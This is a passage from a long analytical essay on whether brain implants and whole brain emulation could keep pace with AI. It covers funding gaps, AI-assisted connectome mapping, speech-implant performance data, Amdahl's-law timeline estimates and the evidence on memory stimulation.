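AI also has far more money behind it than brain interfaces do. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI, and at the start of 2026 they planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year. Among brain-interface companies, Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, Synchron raised $200 million that November, and Merge Labs raised $252 million in January 2026. They will probably spend this combined $1.1 billion or so over several years.

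Funding for whole brain emulation is even smaller, probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. AI companies also employ far more people. OpenAI alone had several thousand employees by the end of 2025, while Neuralink had a few hundred. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation, so few that one person joining or leaving could change the field's course.

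These totals exaggerate the gap in research spending. Much of the AI money pays for data centres that serve customers, and emulation benefits from neuroscience research that nobody counts as emulation. But even if only 1% of what the four companies spent in 2025 went to research, that would be $4 billion, more than a hundred times a yearly emulation budget of $30 million.

Moravec argued in 1998 that a field needs many researchers because progress depends partly on luck, and more people can make more attempts. He imagined a thousand AI researchers with ordinary workstations, who would reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines became powerful enough. If the field fired all but ten of them and bought supercomputers for those ten, the machines would be powerful enough in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. By that reasoning, AI has an advantage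 over brain emulation because far more people work on it.

Hanson answered that the model left out how many trials the job would take, what each would cost, and how the number of successful trials depended on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. If adding people never made research less efficient, the best plan would be to stop work, wait for cheap computers and then hire millions of researchers. He was discussing AI, but his point is also the best reply to pessimism about emulation funding. A field with a small budget today may still grow, and researchers who start later may have much better tools.

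The shortage of money and staff is a reason to expect uploading to arrive late, but it does not show that an upload would be less capable than AI once built. Even if funding surged later, extra staff could not speed up every step. For example, researchers can grow human neurons in dishes to learn how neurons change with experience, but the cells take months to mature however many people work on them.

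## The argument that each field speeds up the others

Slow surgery and small budgets would matter less if AI could do much of the work of developing implants and uploads. Some people also expect brain research to help AI. In *uploads etc*, a post to the extropy-chat mailing list, BillK (2024) wrote that advances in these fields "will need each other to progress together". BillK got the supporting reasons by asking a chatbot whether research into uploading and AGI would assist each other. It answered that brain scanning could show AI developers what human intelligence requires, and that AGI research could suggest new ways to host an uploaded mind. It also said that the two fields draw on the same money and attention, which is a reason to expect one to gain at the other's expense.

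Written out in full, the synergy argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Better AI speeds up brain science, and with it the development of implants and uploading.
2. Better brain science speeds up AI.
3. Better implants make the people who design them more capable, so they design better implants still.
4. Fields that speed one another up advance at about the same pace.

Therefore AI, implants and uploading will advance together, and humans will keep pace with AI.

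Researchers have measured some of AI's help to brain science and found it large. The evidence that brain science helps AI is much weaker, and nobody has yet seen an implant make its designers more capable. Even if the other premises were true, the fourth would still be a problem, because two fields can help each other by very different amounts.

### AI's help with brain maps

The first complete connectome, which mapped the roundworm's roughly 300 neurons, took 16 years of manual work. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a new map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. At the roundworm pace, this map would have taken almost 9,000 years. With AI doing most of the tracing, it took about ten, though human experts still had to check and label the results. It has between six and seven times as many neurons as the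 largest human-verified map in 2020, which covered 25,000. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the new map.

Checking is slow because tracing software sometimes joins two separate neurons or breaks one neuron into pieces. Wrong joins take more work to repair, so developers usually set the software to leave a break when it is unsure. In the male fly this produced roughly 90 million fragments, far too many for anyone to examine. Human proofreaders decide which of the more important fragments belong together, and Zanichelli and colleagues identify this proofreading as the largest cost in mapping a brain with electron microscopes.

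Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a neural network on 40,000 decisions that proofreaders had made about the male fly, then tested it on another 20,000. Only about one in five of the joins that proofreaders considered was correct, so they spent most of their time rejecting bad ones. Out of every 1,000 suggested joins, the network would select 200, and about 180 of those would be correct. A proofreader who checked only the network's selection would do a fifth of the work and find 90% of the correct joins.

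Huang and colleagues then ran the network on about a million small fragments that nobody had examined. It attached 200,000 of them automatically, with an expected error rate below 3%, which would have taken one person four years. Yet the share of synapses with a known neuron on both sides rose by only 1.3 percentage points, because proofreaders start with the fragments that carry the most synapses and each one left over adds little. People would probably have skipped this work, so the network made the map more complete but didn't save four years of labour. Huang and colleagues do not expect automatic tracing to make proofreaders unnecessary in the near term.

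The gains for mammals are larger. In a sample of mouse cortex, Google's latest tracing system, PATHFINDER, makes about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method when tracing axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals. This could let proofreaders work up to 84 times as fast as previously estimated for a whole mouse brain. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) trained a second AI model on 1,795 real axons to generate artificial neuron shapes, and experts could not tell its fragments from real ones. When these shapes made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, its errors fell by another 4.4%.

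Januszewski and Rieger calculate that this small improvement would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a complete mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, well over 3,000 person-years would remain. More savings are likely and may come from different methods. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4% cut in manual proofreading time on one dataset, using a technique that needs no additional training.

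Another approach is to change the tissue so that software can trace neurons more easily. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, compare today's tracing to following millions of tracks on a black-and-white subway map. Their method in effect colours the tracks by giving neurons genes for different combinations of protein tags, which researchers can see under a light microscope. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* describes a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus. Software that used the tags together with the neurons' shapes traced labelled neurons eight times as accurately.

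Chemistry and genetics contributed much of that gain, along with AI. E11 Bio (2024), the research organisation that developed the method, had predicted that it could make mapping a whole brain at least 100 times cheaper, but a test on such a small sample cannot confirm that. To use the method for uploading, doctors would also have to get the genes into a living person's neurons.

### AI's help with speech implants

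AI improves speech implants mainly by making better use of the signals they already collect. A person who has lost the ability to speak tries to say a sentence while electrodes record from the brain. A neural network turns the recording into probabilities for phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. A language model then searches for a sentence that fits both the sounds and ordinary English. In the baseline system in *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (2024), a simple model generated candidate sentences using statistics about five-word sequences, and a large language model then rescored them.

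The benchmark was a competition in which every team worked from the same recordings, so any improvement had to come from software. On 1,200 test sentences, the baseline system got 9.7% of words wrong and the winning one 5.8%, a 40% reduction in errors. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) attributes the largest gains to combining the predictions of different decoders and rescoring them with language models. For example, *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) describes a top entry on the benchmark's leaderboard that used ten versions of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. A large language model merged their answers into one sentence.

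It is harder to estimate how well the electrodes and the phoneme decoder would work on their own. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) describes a network that turns brain recordings straight into letters, with no separate language model. The network got 23.8% of characters wrong. If the errors fell at random, about a quarter of five-letter words would be intact, but real errors tend to cluster, which would leave more words intact.

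With a language model, the results are far better. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a participant with ALS whose implant at first got 9.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The error rate later fell to 2.5% when the participant copied sentences and 3.7% in conversation. These numbers suggest that today's speech implants depend heavily on language models. They don't show exactly how much of the accuracy is due to the language model, because they come from different tests and systems, and a better network might extract more from the same electrodes.

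A language model can correct so many errors because sentences are predictable. When the brain signal is unclear, the model fills in what an English speaker would probably say, but it adds no information from the brain. These corrections are very useful to someone who wants to talk to their family. They would be less useful to someone trying to match an AI, because the AI can already predict which words usually go together, and original ideas are harder for a language model to predict.

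### What brain science gives back to AI

The basic idea of a neural network came from the brain, and the convolutional networks that later became good at recognising images drew on studies of vision. But most recent advances came from engineering and mathematics. They include the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the methods for training very large models efficiently.

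Ideas have sometimes also moved from AI to neuroscience. Temporal-difference learning, published in 1988, lets a program learn from the differences between its successive predictions. Nearly a decade later, neuroscientists found that the activity of dopamine neurons fit this method.

A rough estimate from 2026 suggests that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AI forward by slightly less than a day. It assumes that neuroscience is responsible for about 3% of AI progress, or 11 days' worth in a year, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. The gain is therefore 7% of 11 days. If both percentages were 10%, it would be about four days.

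The 3% is little more than a guess based on past discoveries, and one breakthrough could make it far too low. Suppose that in each decade neuroscience had a 20% chance of a discovery that advanced AI by five years. The average gain would be one year per decade, which would raise the 3% to 10%. Even then, $100 million would advance AI by less than three days. So at current levels of knowledge and spending, there is little reason to think emulation research is speeding up AI much.

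Some opponents of emulation research expect it to speed up AI much more as the research succeeds. They argue that nobody can emulate a whole brain without first learning to emulate parts of one. A partial emulation might be an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or a program that uses the learning rules of the cortex without reproducing any particular person. AI developers could use such results immediately. They would need only a few useful ideas, whereas a faithful upload has to get almost everything right, including the person's memory, emotions and capacity to learn. A project that solved most but not all of the problems could therefore speed up AI considerably without ever producing an upload.

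On this view, neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI because it has not yet discovered much about how brains learn, so its past record is a poor guide to its future contribution. The danger would come from discovering the brain's update rules, which govern how it learns. Without these rules, an emulation might behave like a person for only about half a minute. Anyone who wanted a useful upload would therefore have to find them, and could hardly do so without making them available to AI developers. If researchers could not find the rules, they might train an artificial network to replace them. The result might work well, but it would be less like the original person and more like ordinary AI.

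A project could try to keep its discoveries secret until the upload was finished, but it would need a large team for many years, and staff who left would take much of what they knew with them. Opponents worry less about connectomes because a wiring diagram alone does not contain the rules for learning.

The argument depends on the brain having methods that AI still lacks and that would run well on computer chips. The brain's learning rules evolved to work in living cells, so they might bring little benefit to AI. Developers could also build AGI before neuroscientists find those rules. The most direct test would be for an AI company to use a learning rule from neurons to train a better model than existing methods can. Flourish, which reportedly has $500 million in funding, is looking for the brain's core algorithm and may provide some evidence. If the opponents are right, people who hope to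 upload themselves in time to match AI will have helped AI get further ahead.

### Implants for the people who make them

Some optimists imagine giving everyone at Neuralink an implant that improves their thinking. The engineers would then design a better implant, which would make them more intelligent again, and so on. David Pearce's *The Biointelligence Explosion* describes a broader version. People would use stem cells to grow larger brains, which could then drive further expansion, and they would also add neurochips and brain-computer interfaces.

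This cycle cannot start until an implant makes a healthy engineer better at engineering, and no such implant exists. The argument also depends on intelligence being the limit on progress in implants, when much of the delay comes from surgery and from following patients afterwards. If each new generation took two years to design and three to test, and each made the engineers 10% faster at design, the first upgrade would save about two months. After ten upgrades the engineers would work 2.6 times as fast, but a new generation would still take almost four years. More intelligent engineers might also find quicker ways to test implants safely, which would speed up the cycle much more.

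Engineers can also use AI without surgery, so the implant would have to give them an advantage over colleagues who only had good software. If it did, AI companies would want it for their own researchers. They have far more money than implant companies, so the first effective implant might speed up AI as much as it sped up implants. AI already has a similar cycle, in which researchers use each model to help develop the next, without waiting for anyone to recover from surgery.

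### Why helping each other does not mean keeping pace

People can favour developing AI and human technology together without expecting them to advance at the same pace. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) want AGI to develop alongside internet tools that help people with very different views find shared values. They also want to connect early AGI closely to humanity through the internet, to make it more likely to be friendly. But they expect self-improving AGI to become vastly more intelligent than any system in which humans play a significant part.

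Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. The same formula applies to research. If a share *p* of the work can go *S* times faster and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*S*)

As *S* grows, the part that cannot speed up soon takes most of the time. If *p* is 0.7, for example, the whole job can get at most about 3.3 times faster, however large *S* becomes.

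In a hypothetical case, AGI is five years away without help from AI, and human emulation is thirty years away. AI then speeds up 90% of AI research and 70% of emulation research by a factor of 100, so AGI takes about 0.55 years and emulation about 9.2. The lag shrinks from 25 years to about 8.7, but emulation goes from taking 6 times as long as AGI to about 17 times as long.

All these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The table shows what happens when they change.

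| Speed-up (*S*) | Share of AI work that speeds up | Share of emulation work that speeds up | Years to AGI | Years to emulation | Lag in years | Emulation time divided by AGI time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5 | 30 | 25 | 6 |
| 100 | 90% | 70% | 0.55 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 17 |
| 10 | 90% | 70% | 0.95 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 12 |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 0.55 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 100 | 50% | 70% | 2.5 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
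| 100 | 90% | 99% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.1 |

In that example, the speed-up shortens the lag between AGI and the first emulation from 25 years to 8.7, but it could still leave uploaded people further behind AI. AI research goes about nine times faster than before. If it continued at that speed after AGI, AI would make about 80 years of progress at the old rate before the first emulation arrived, compared with 25 years of progress without any speed-up.

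This happens whenever AI can speed up a larger share of AI research than of emulation research by the same factor. It probably can, because more of the work on emulation is physical. AI research has slow steps too, such as building data centres and waiting for large models to finish training. If those steps limited the speed-up to half of AI research, as in the fifth row, emulation would do better in relative terms as well as in years. But if 90% of AI research could speed up, more than 99% of emulation research would have to speed up for the two to arrive at the same time.

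The calculation also assumes that both fields get the full speed-up immediately. AI might not help emulation researchers much until it was close to AGI. If AGI still took five years and emulation research had no help until then, 25 years of work would remain. If AI then made 70% of that work 100 times faster, the remaining work would take about 7.7 years.

### How soon uploads could follow AGI

Emulation might follow AGI much sooner than these examples suggest. Another rough estimate from 2026 is that the delay would be at least about six months, and probably more than a year. It assumes that AI soon becomes far more capable than human researchers, so it can trace neurons, correct errors and plan experiments at almost no cost. Most of the remaining delay would come from physical work.

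Researchers would first need to work out the update rules, from neurons grown in dishes or from detailed simulations of their molecules. They would then test the whole process on a mouse, because a human scan destroys the brain. They could reasonably scan a person only after that, and preparing the tissue would take several weeks even with unlimited equipment. They could build microscopes during the other work, but they would have to do the main steps in order.

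To finish in six months, the researchers would need the simulations to work well, every stage to succeed the first time, and about $10 billion for equipment. A cautious team might insist on emulating a monkey before a human, which would add time. Long-term behaviour would be especially hard to check. Testing whether an emulation still resembled the original after a year of new experiences would take a full year, unless the emulation ran faster than a living brain.

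On the invented timetable above, 25 years of emulation work would remain when AGI arrived. To finish it in one year, AI would have to make about 97% of it 100 times faster. The short estimate therefore holds only if better thinking or more equipment could fix almost all of today's delays. That may be true of tracing neurons, but it is much less certain for update rules, because nobody knows how many experiments they would require.

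Even so, the estimate gives some support to the argument for synergy. Because of AI's help, someone who mainly wants to be uploaded might have to wait only a year or two after AGI. If AI stopped improving soon after AGI, or governments kept it at that level, the first uploads might also arrive while AI was still fairly close to human ability. But AI would have to come first to provide that help. If it kept improving nine times as fast as before, it would make nine years of progress at the old rate in the year that researchers spent on the first upload.

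## How fast brain implants are improving

Brain implants, unlike uploads, already have users. Researchers publish how fast people speak or type with them, how often the software gets a word wrong, and how long the electrodes last. These measurements now cover enough years to show a trend.

### From a spike to a word

Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who can still move his eyes and, slightly, his neck, has the most thoroughly documented speech implant. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. In the summer of 2023, surgeons placed four small arrays in the part of his cortex that controls the speech muscles. Each array has 64 electrodes 1.5 millimetres long, and wires connect the arrays to sockets fixed to his skull.

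When Harrell tries to speak, the neurons that used to drive his speech muscles still fire. Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second, and a spike, the pulse of a neuron firing nearby, appears as a brief dip. The software counts a spike whenever the voltage dips by more than four and a half times the electrode's usual noise. Spikes from fainter neurons blur together, so the software also measures the signal's overall strength at the frequencies where spikes occur. It records both measurements from each of 256 electrodes every 20 milliseconds, which gives 512 numbers each time.

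Every 80 milliseconds the decoder, a neural network, estimates from these the probability that Harrell is attempting each of 39 English phonemes, or none. It learned this from sentences he had either copied from a screen or confirmed as correct. A language model then turns the phonemes into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on the screen as he tries to speak. When he stops, the software re-evaluates the whole sentence, which takes about one second if it has fewer than 20 words and about five if it is longer. A synthetic voice modelled on old recordings of him can then read it aloud.

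The signals drift from day to day, so a decoder that never changed would get worse. Harrell's decoder keeps training in the background on what he has just said.

To move a cursor, Harrell imagines moving his right hand, and to click he imagines squeezing it. A second network converts the signals into the cursor's speed and direction, and a third detects clicks. Surgeons had chosen the implant sites for speech, but neurons there also carry enough information about the hand. Each day Harrell aims at targets on the screen while the software matches his brain activity to the movements he must be intending, and he has control within about a minute. He can also see the cursor going off course and correct it as it moves, which isn't possible with a wrongly decoded word.

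Neuralink's implant records the same kind of signal. Its 1,024 electrodes sit on flexible threads that a robot sews into the cortex, and a coin-sized device sends the data wirelessly, so nothing protrudes from the head.

### Speed, errors and hours of use

Before the operation, Harrell could produce 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, or 6.8 through someone trained to understand his speech. With the implant, he averaged 56 words a minute over almost two million words. He used it at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present and kept a full-time job.

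His hours of use rose steeply. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) reported 248 hours of conversation over the first 32 weeks, or about eight hours a week. Card and colleagues' later figures imply roughly 60 hours a week. Better software helped, but use rose mainly because regulators allowed his carers to connect the equipment themselves. This takes them about 20 minutes, and the system has then run for up to 19 hours. The computers still fill a wheeled rack that cannot leave the house. According to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), the researchers want to make the system smaller and more durable, and to test it in more people.

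The system's accuracy depends on how Harrell speaks. When he copied sentences and tried to voice them, it got more than 99% of words right at 31 words a minute. When he only mouthed them, which tires him less, it got 96.5% right at 50 words a minute. In everyday conversation, which is harder, he rated 53% of his sentences as entirely correct, fixed another 13% himself, and called 26% mostly correct. He marked strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error, and he often ran several sentences together. The system got one 215-word utterance entirely right.

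Neuralink announced a faster result on 28 October 2026. In the first week of use, one participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute with 5.8% of words wrong, again from a vocabulary of 125,000. The company did not say whether the participant was copying sentences or talking freely, and Harrell's experience suggests this could make a large difference. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the trial will recruit about six people. The trial's main purpose is to count harmful events over twelve months, with speech as a secondary measure. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists it as running from October 2025 to October 2028.

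The table compares this with earlier results. Every row describes a single person, and all three UC Davis rows describe Harrell.

| Year | Team | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | UC San Francisco | 15 | 50 | 25.6% |
| 2023 | Stanford | 62 | 125,000 | 23.8% |
| 2023 | UC San Francisco | 78 | over 1,000 | about 25% |
| 2024 | UC Davis | about 30 | 125,000 | 2.5% |
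| 2026 | UC Davis, voiced | 31 | 125,000 | under 1% |
| 2026 | UC Davis, mouthed | 50 | 125,000 | 3.5% |
| 2026 | Neuralink | 75 | 125,000 | 5.8% |

The 2021 figures come from Physics World. 江流川's 2026 commentary, *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* ("Musk, Who Got ALS Patients to Speak, Is Not Yet in First Place"), points out that the San Francisco team was already slightly faster in 2023. Top speed has therefore hardly changed in three years, but errors at that speed have fallen by about three quarters. In 2023 the two leading systems got one word in four wrong, which limited their usefulness, as Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use* (2024) noted.

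Harrell has had the same electrodes throughout, so his gains between 2024 and 2026 came from better software, more training data and practice. That is some evidence that implants can improve without new surgery. But an error rate below 1% leaves little room to improve accuracy, at least on copied sentences. Further progress has to come from speed, and people normally talk at about 160 words a minute.

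Decoding imagined speech might help, because the user would not have to attempt any movement. In 2025 a Stanford team tried this with four people and decoded up to 74% of words correctly from a large vocabulary, about the same accuracy as decoders of attempted speech had reached two years earlier.

Implants that read hand movements are slower. Blackwell (2026) describes a paralysed man who typed 22 words a minute by imagining tapping the keys of an ordinary keyboard, with 1.6% of the words wrong. People his age type about 27 words a minute on a smartphone. Selecting letters with a cursor is slower still. In an account on TechYes, a reporter describes watching Neuralink's third participant, Brad Smith, take 77 seconds to write 16 words.

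Researchers often score cursor control in bits per second, using a grid of squares in which one lights up as the target. Card and colleagues used 196 squares, which makes a correct choice worth about 7.6 bits. Harrell's 2.9 bits per second therefore amounts to one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Noland Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second on its own version of the task, against about 10 for its engineers with a mouse. Harrell also tried the task with an eye tracker, a camera-based alternative that needs no surgery. The implant was more than three times as fast on small squares, but on a grid of 36 larger ones the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 bits per second to the implant's 1.7.

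More than 90% of the electrodes on each of Harrell's arrays could still detect spikes after 19 months. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes a person with ALS who used a simpler implant at home for seven years. It eventually became unreliable because the brain signals weakened. There was no sign of a technical fault, so the disease was probably responsible. The same hardware might work for longer in a healthy user, but they would also want it to last for decades.

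### Users and regulators

A year after its first operation, Neuralink had implanted its device in three people, who were using it for an average of 6.5 hours a day, according to The Debrief. Reuters put the total at 12 people in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. By November it had passed 30. Growth seems to have slowed, since nine people joined in about four months and then about ten in the next ten months. The company has approval for a pivotal trial, but Silverman notes that it has not announced how many people will take part or for how long.

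Its American rivals are at similar or earlier stages. When Neuralink had seven users, Neurotech Reports judged it far behind Blackrock Neurotech, which makes the arrays in Harrell's brain. Paradromics, a company in Texas, announced in September 2026 that its first participant had held a phone conversation with her grandchildren in words she chose herself. Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing a mesh with 16 electrodes through a vein.

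China is ahead on regulatory approval. Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, reports that China's regulator approved Neuracle's NEO in March 2026, making it the first invasive interface approved anywhere for clinical use. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) describes the first commercial operation, performed in Shanghai that July on a patient whose hand had been impaired since a car accident ten years earlier. Qi (2026), in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*, reports that a flexible implant from another Chinese company, NeuroXess, is in fast-track review and that the regulator issued rules for classifying such devices in June. Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum* reports that about 120 people in China have lived with an implant for more than a month.

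The approved device, NEO, reads very little of the brain. Its eight electrodes rest on the outside of the brain's tough outer membrane, and it helps the wearer grasp things by controlling an external aid. This placement lowers the risk to brain tissue but blurs the signals of many neurons together. NEO is the first product on the market, but its approval is little help in predicting how soon regulators will accept the thousands of electrodes inside the cortex that the ambitious plans require.

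### The growth in recorded neurons

In *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis* (2011), the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording examined 56 studies published over five decades and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years.

Human implants have kept to roughly that pace. The first person in the BrainGate trials, in 2004, had an array with 96 working channels, and Neuralink's first participant received 1,024 electrodes twenty years later, which is a doubling about every six years. However, counting installed electrodes overstates the trend, because many do not work. In August 2024, Musk estimated that only about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's second participant were giving signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The share in the first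 participant had been 15 to 20%.

Sotala and Valpola thought that joining two brains would take at least millions of connections. Starting from 1,024 in 2024 and doubling every six years, implants would reach one million electrodes in the early 2080s. Doubling every two years would get them there around 2044, and doubling every year around 2034. A fairly modest change in the rate therefore moves the date by decades, and an old trend is weak evidence about what a well-funded company with AI tools can do. Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading AI models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. At four times a year, it grows more than ten thousandfold in the seven years it takes the number of recorded neurons to double, though neither figure measures ability directly.

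Recording with light has already broken the old trend in animals. Researchers give mice a gene that makes neurons glow when they fire, replace part of the skull with glass, and film the cortex through a microscope. In 2021 a group at Rockefeller University recorded about a million neurons this way. The method samples each neuron only about twice a second, too slowly to time individual spikes, and it cannot image far into a brain as large as a human's. Using it in people would also require gene therapy. Merge Labs plans to address the depth problem by making neurons visible to ultrasound.

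More electrodes improve decoding. The Stanford team estimated in 2023 that doubling their number would cut a speech implant's errors nearly in half. Such gains bring the user closer to healthy speech but would stop there, since even a perfect speech implant would let someone talk only as fast as they can form sentences.

### Whether the brain could use a faster connection

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom doubted that implants would make healthy people much more intelligent. He pointed out that each eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and that a large part of the cortex specialises in interpreting them. Sending in more data would not make anyone think or learn faster unless the rest of the brain could also process it faster. Upgrading all of that processing would mean building something close to an artificial brain, and anyone who could do that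 would already have human-level AI and could run it on a computer without surgery. Bostrom also thought that a healthy person could get most of the benefits of an implant from screens, keyboards and voice, at much less risk.

He saw another difficulty in sending thoughts directly. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, whereas computers can exchange files because they share formats. The pattern of firing that stands for "justice" in one person's brain would be meaningless in another's. People get around this slowly with language, by translating ideas into words and back.

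*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, puts the information rate of human behaviour at 10 bits per second. They based this on how many possible actions a person chooses between, and how quickly. A very good typist presses about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so typing conveys about 10 bits per second. Ordinary speech conveys about 13. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorises one of 43 quintillion arrangements, or about 65 bits, in five and a half seconds, a rate of some 12 bits per second.

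By the same measure, Harrell's 56 words a minute come to a little under 5 bits per second and Neuralink's 75 to about 6, before allowing for errors. Zheng and Meister expected a healthy Neuralink user to communicate at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that a telephone would work just as well. If they are right, speech implants are already about halfway to the limit.

In a 2025 reply, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued that Zheng and Meister had based their figure mainly on deliberate choices and left out the rapid control of the body, which handles far more information. Someone running down a rocky path adjusts dozens of muscles many times a second without thinking about it. An implant that used those circuits might exceed 10 bits per second, but it is less clear that this would help with a proof or a business plan, which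 depend on slow, deliberate thinking.

People who expect gains from writing to the brain also answer that the number of bits matters less than where they arrive. A 2021 experiment at the University of Pittsburgh is good evidence for this. A paralysed man controlled a robot arm through electrodes in his motor cortex and at first judged its grip by eye. Researchers then connected touch sensors in the robot's fingers to electrodes in the part of his cortex that feels the hand. His typical time to pick up an object and move it fell from 21 seconds to 10. The touch signal carried a tiny fraction of the information his eyes did, but it went to circuits that already processed touch from the hand. Cochlear implants likewise restore people's ability to understand speech with about 20 electrodes, after the brain has had months to adapt.

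Both devices send signals to circuits that evolved to receive them. No part of the cortex evolved to receive database queries or lines of code, so a device that sent those would depend on the brain learning a new kind of input, as Sotala and Valpola hoped it would. The next devices that write to the brain also aim to restore lost senses. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists an upcoming trial of an implant for blind people, which follows tests in a blind cat.

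### Devices that improve memory

Stimulation could also help by putting the brain into a better state for learning, without carrying new information. Most of the evidence comes from people with epilepsy who have electrodes in their brains so that surgeons can find where their seizures begin. Some volunteer for memory tests during the days they spend waiting for seizures.

In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California reported the largest effect. They recorded neurons in the hippocampus, where new memories form, while patients looked at pictures, and built a mathematical model of the firing patterns that preceded correct answers. Then they stimulated the hippocampus with the pattern the model predicted for each person. Eight patients did about 37% better on a short-term memory task and 35% better on a later test of whether they recognised the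 pictures.

Youssef Ezzyat, Michael Kahana and colleagues took a simpler approach in the same year. As each of 25 patients studied lists of words, software estimated from their brain activity whether they were likely to remember the current word, and stimulated the side of the brain only when they seemed unlikely to. Recall rose by 15%. In 2023 Kahana's group got a 19% improvement in eight people with memory problems caused by a head injury.

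The timing and location of stimulation seem crucial. When Joshua Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring area in 49 patients without adjusting the stimulation to their brain activity, the patients' memory got worse. All these experiments compared patients with themselves over a few sessions, testing their memory for lists and pictures. None tested whether stimulation could help someone learn a language or a profession faster.

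Evidence on reasoning is thinner. In a 2023 study by Nicholas Schiff and colleagues, five people with lasting damage from head injuries received electrodes deep in the brain, in an area that helps keep the cortex alert. After three months of stimulation, they were on average 32% faster at a test of joining numbers and letters in alternating order. The test measures attention and mental flexibility more than reasoning, and the participants had a deficit to recover from.

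Patients like these have the most room to improve. Ezzyat's method works by intervening when the brain is about to fail to store something, so it would have fewer chances to help a person with an excellent memory. A healthy student might still benefit, since everyone forgets most of what they read, but nobody has tested this in a trial.

Very few healthy people have had any such implant. In 2002 Kevin Warwick had 100 electrodes placed in a nerve in his arm and learned to sense the distance of objects through an ultrasonic detector, which was a new ability but not a mental one. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy, a pioneer of speech implants, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his own healthy brain. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, recorded his neurons for a few weeks after his speech returned, and had much of the hardware removed within three months. He collected useful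 data on how the brain produces speech, but the device did not make him better at anything.

Scientists have run many more tests of weak electrical stimulation through the scalp, which needs no surgery. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues reviewed studies that gave healthy adults a single session of steady current, and found no reliable effect on thinking. A 2023 analysis of alternating current by Shrey Grover, Robert Reinhart and colleagues found modest improvements in mental performance across 102 studies and nearly 2,900 people, some healthy and some not.

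Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, says that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe in patients. To test whether such implants help people keep pace with AI, a trial would need to compare those volunteers with people using the same software on an ordinary screen.

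## What it would take to scan a human brain

No one has uploaded a brain, so the best evidence on how close uploading is comes from progress on the steps it requires. One step is mapping a whole brain in enough detail to find every synapse. Researchers have done this for a worm and a few fruit flies. A human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's, so how close uploading is depends much on how many microscopes, people and years it would take to map one.

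### Two ways to see a synapse

The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues say researchers need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometres on each side.

Electron microscopes reach that resolution easily. Before slicing the tissue, technicians stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the membranes around cells stand out. The microscope then sweeps a beam of electrons across each slice. The most advanced machines split the beam into 91 smaller ones, which scan neighbouring patches at the same time.

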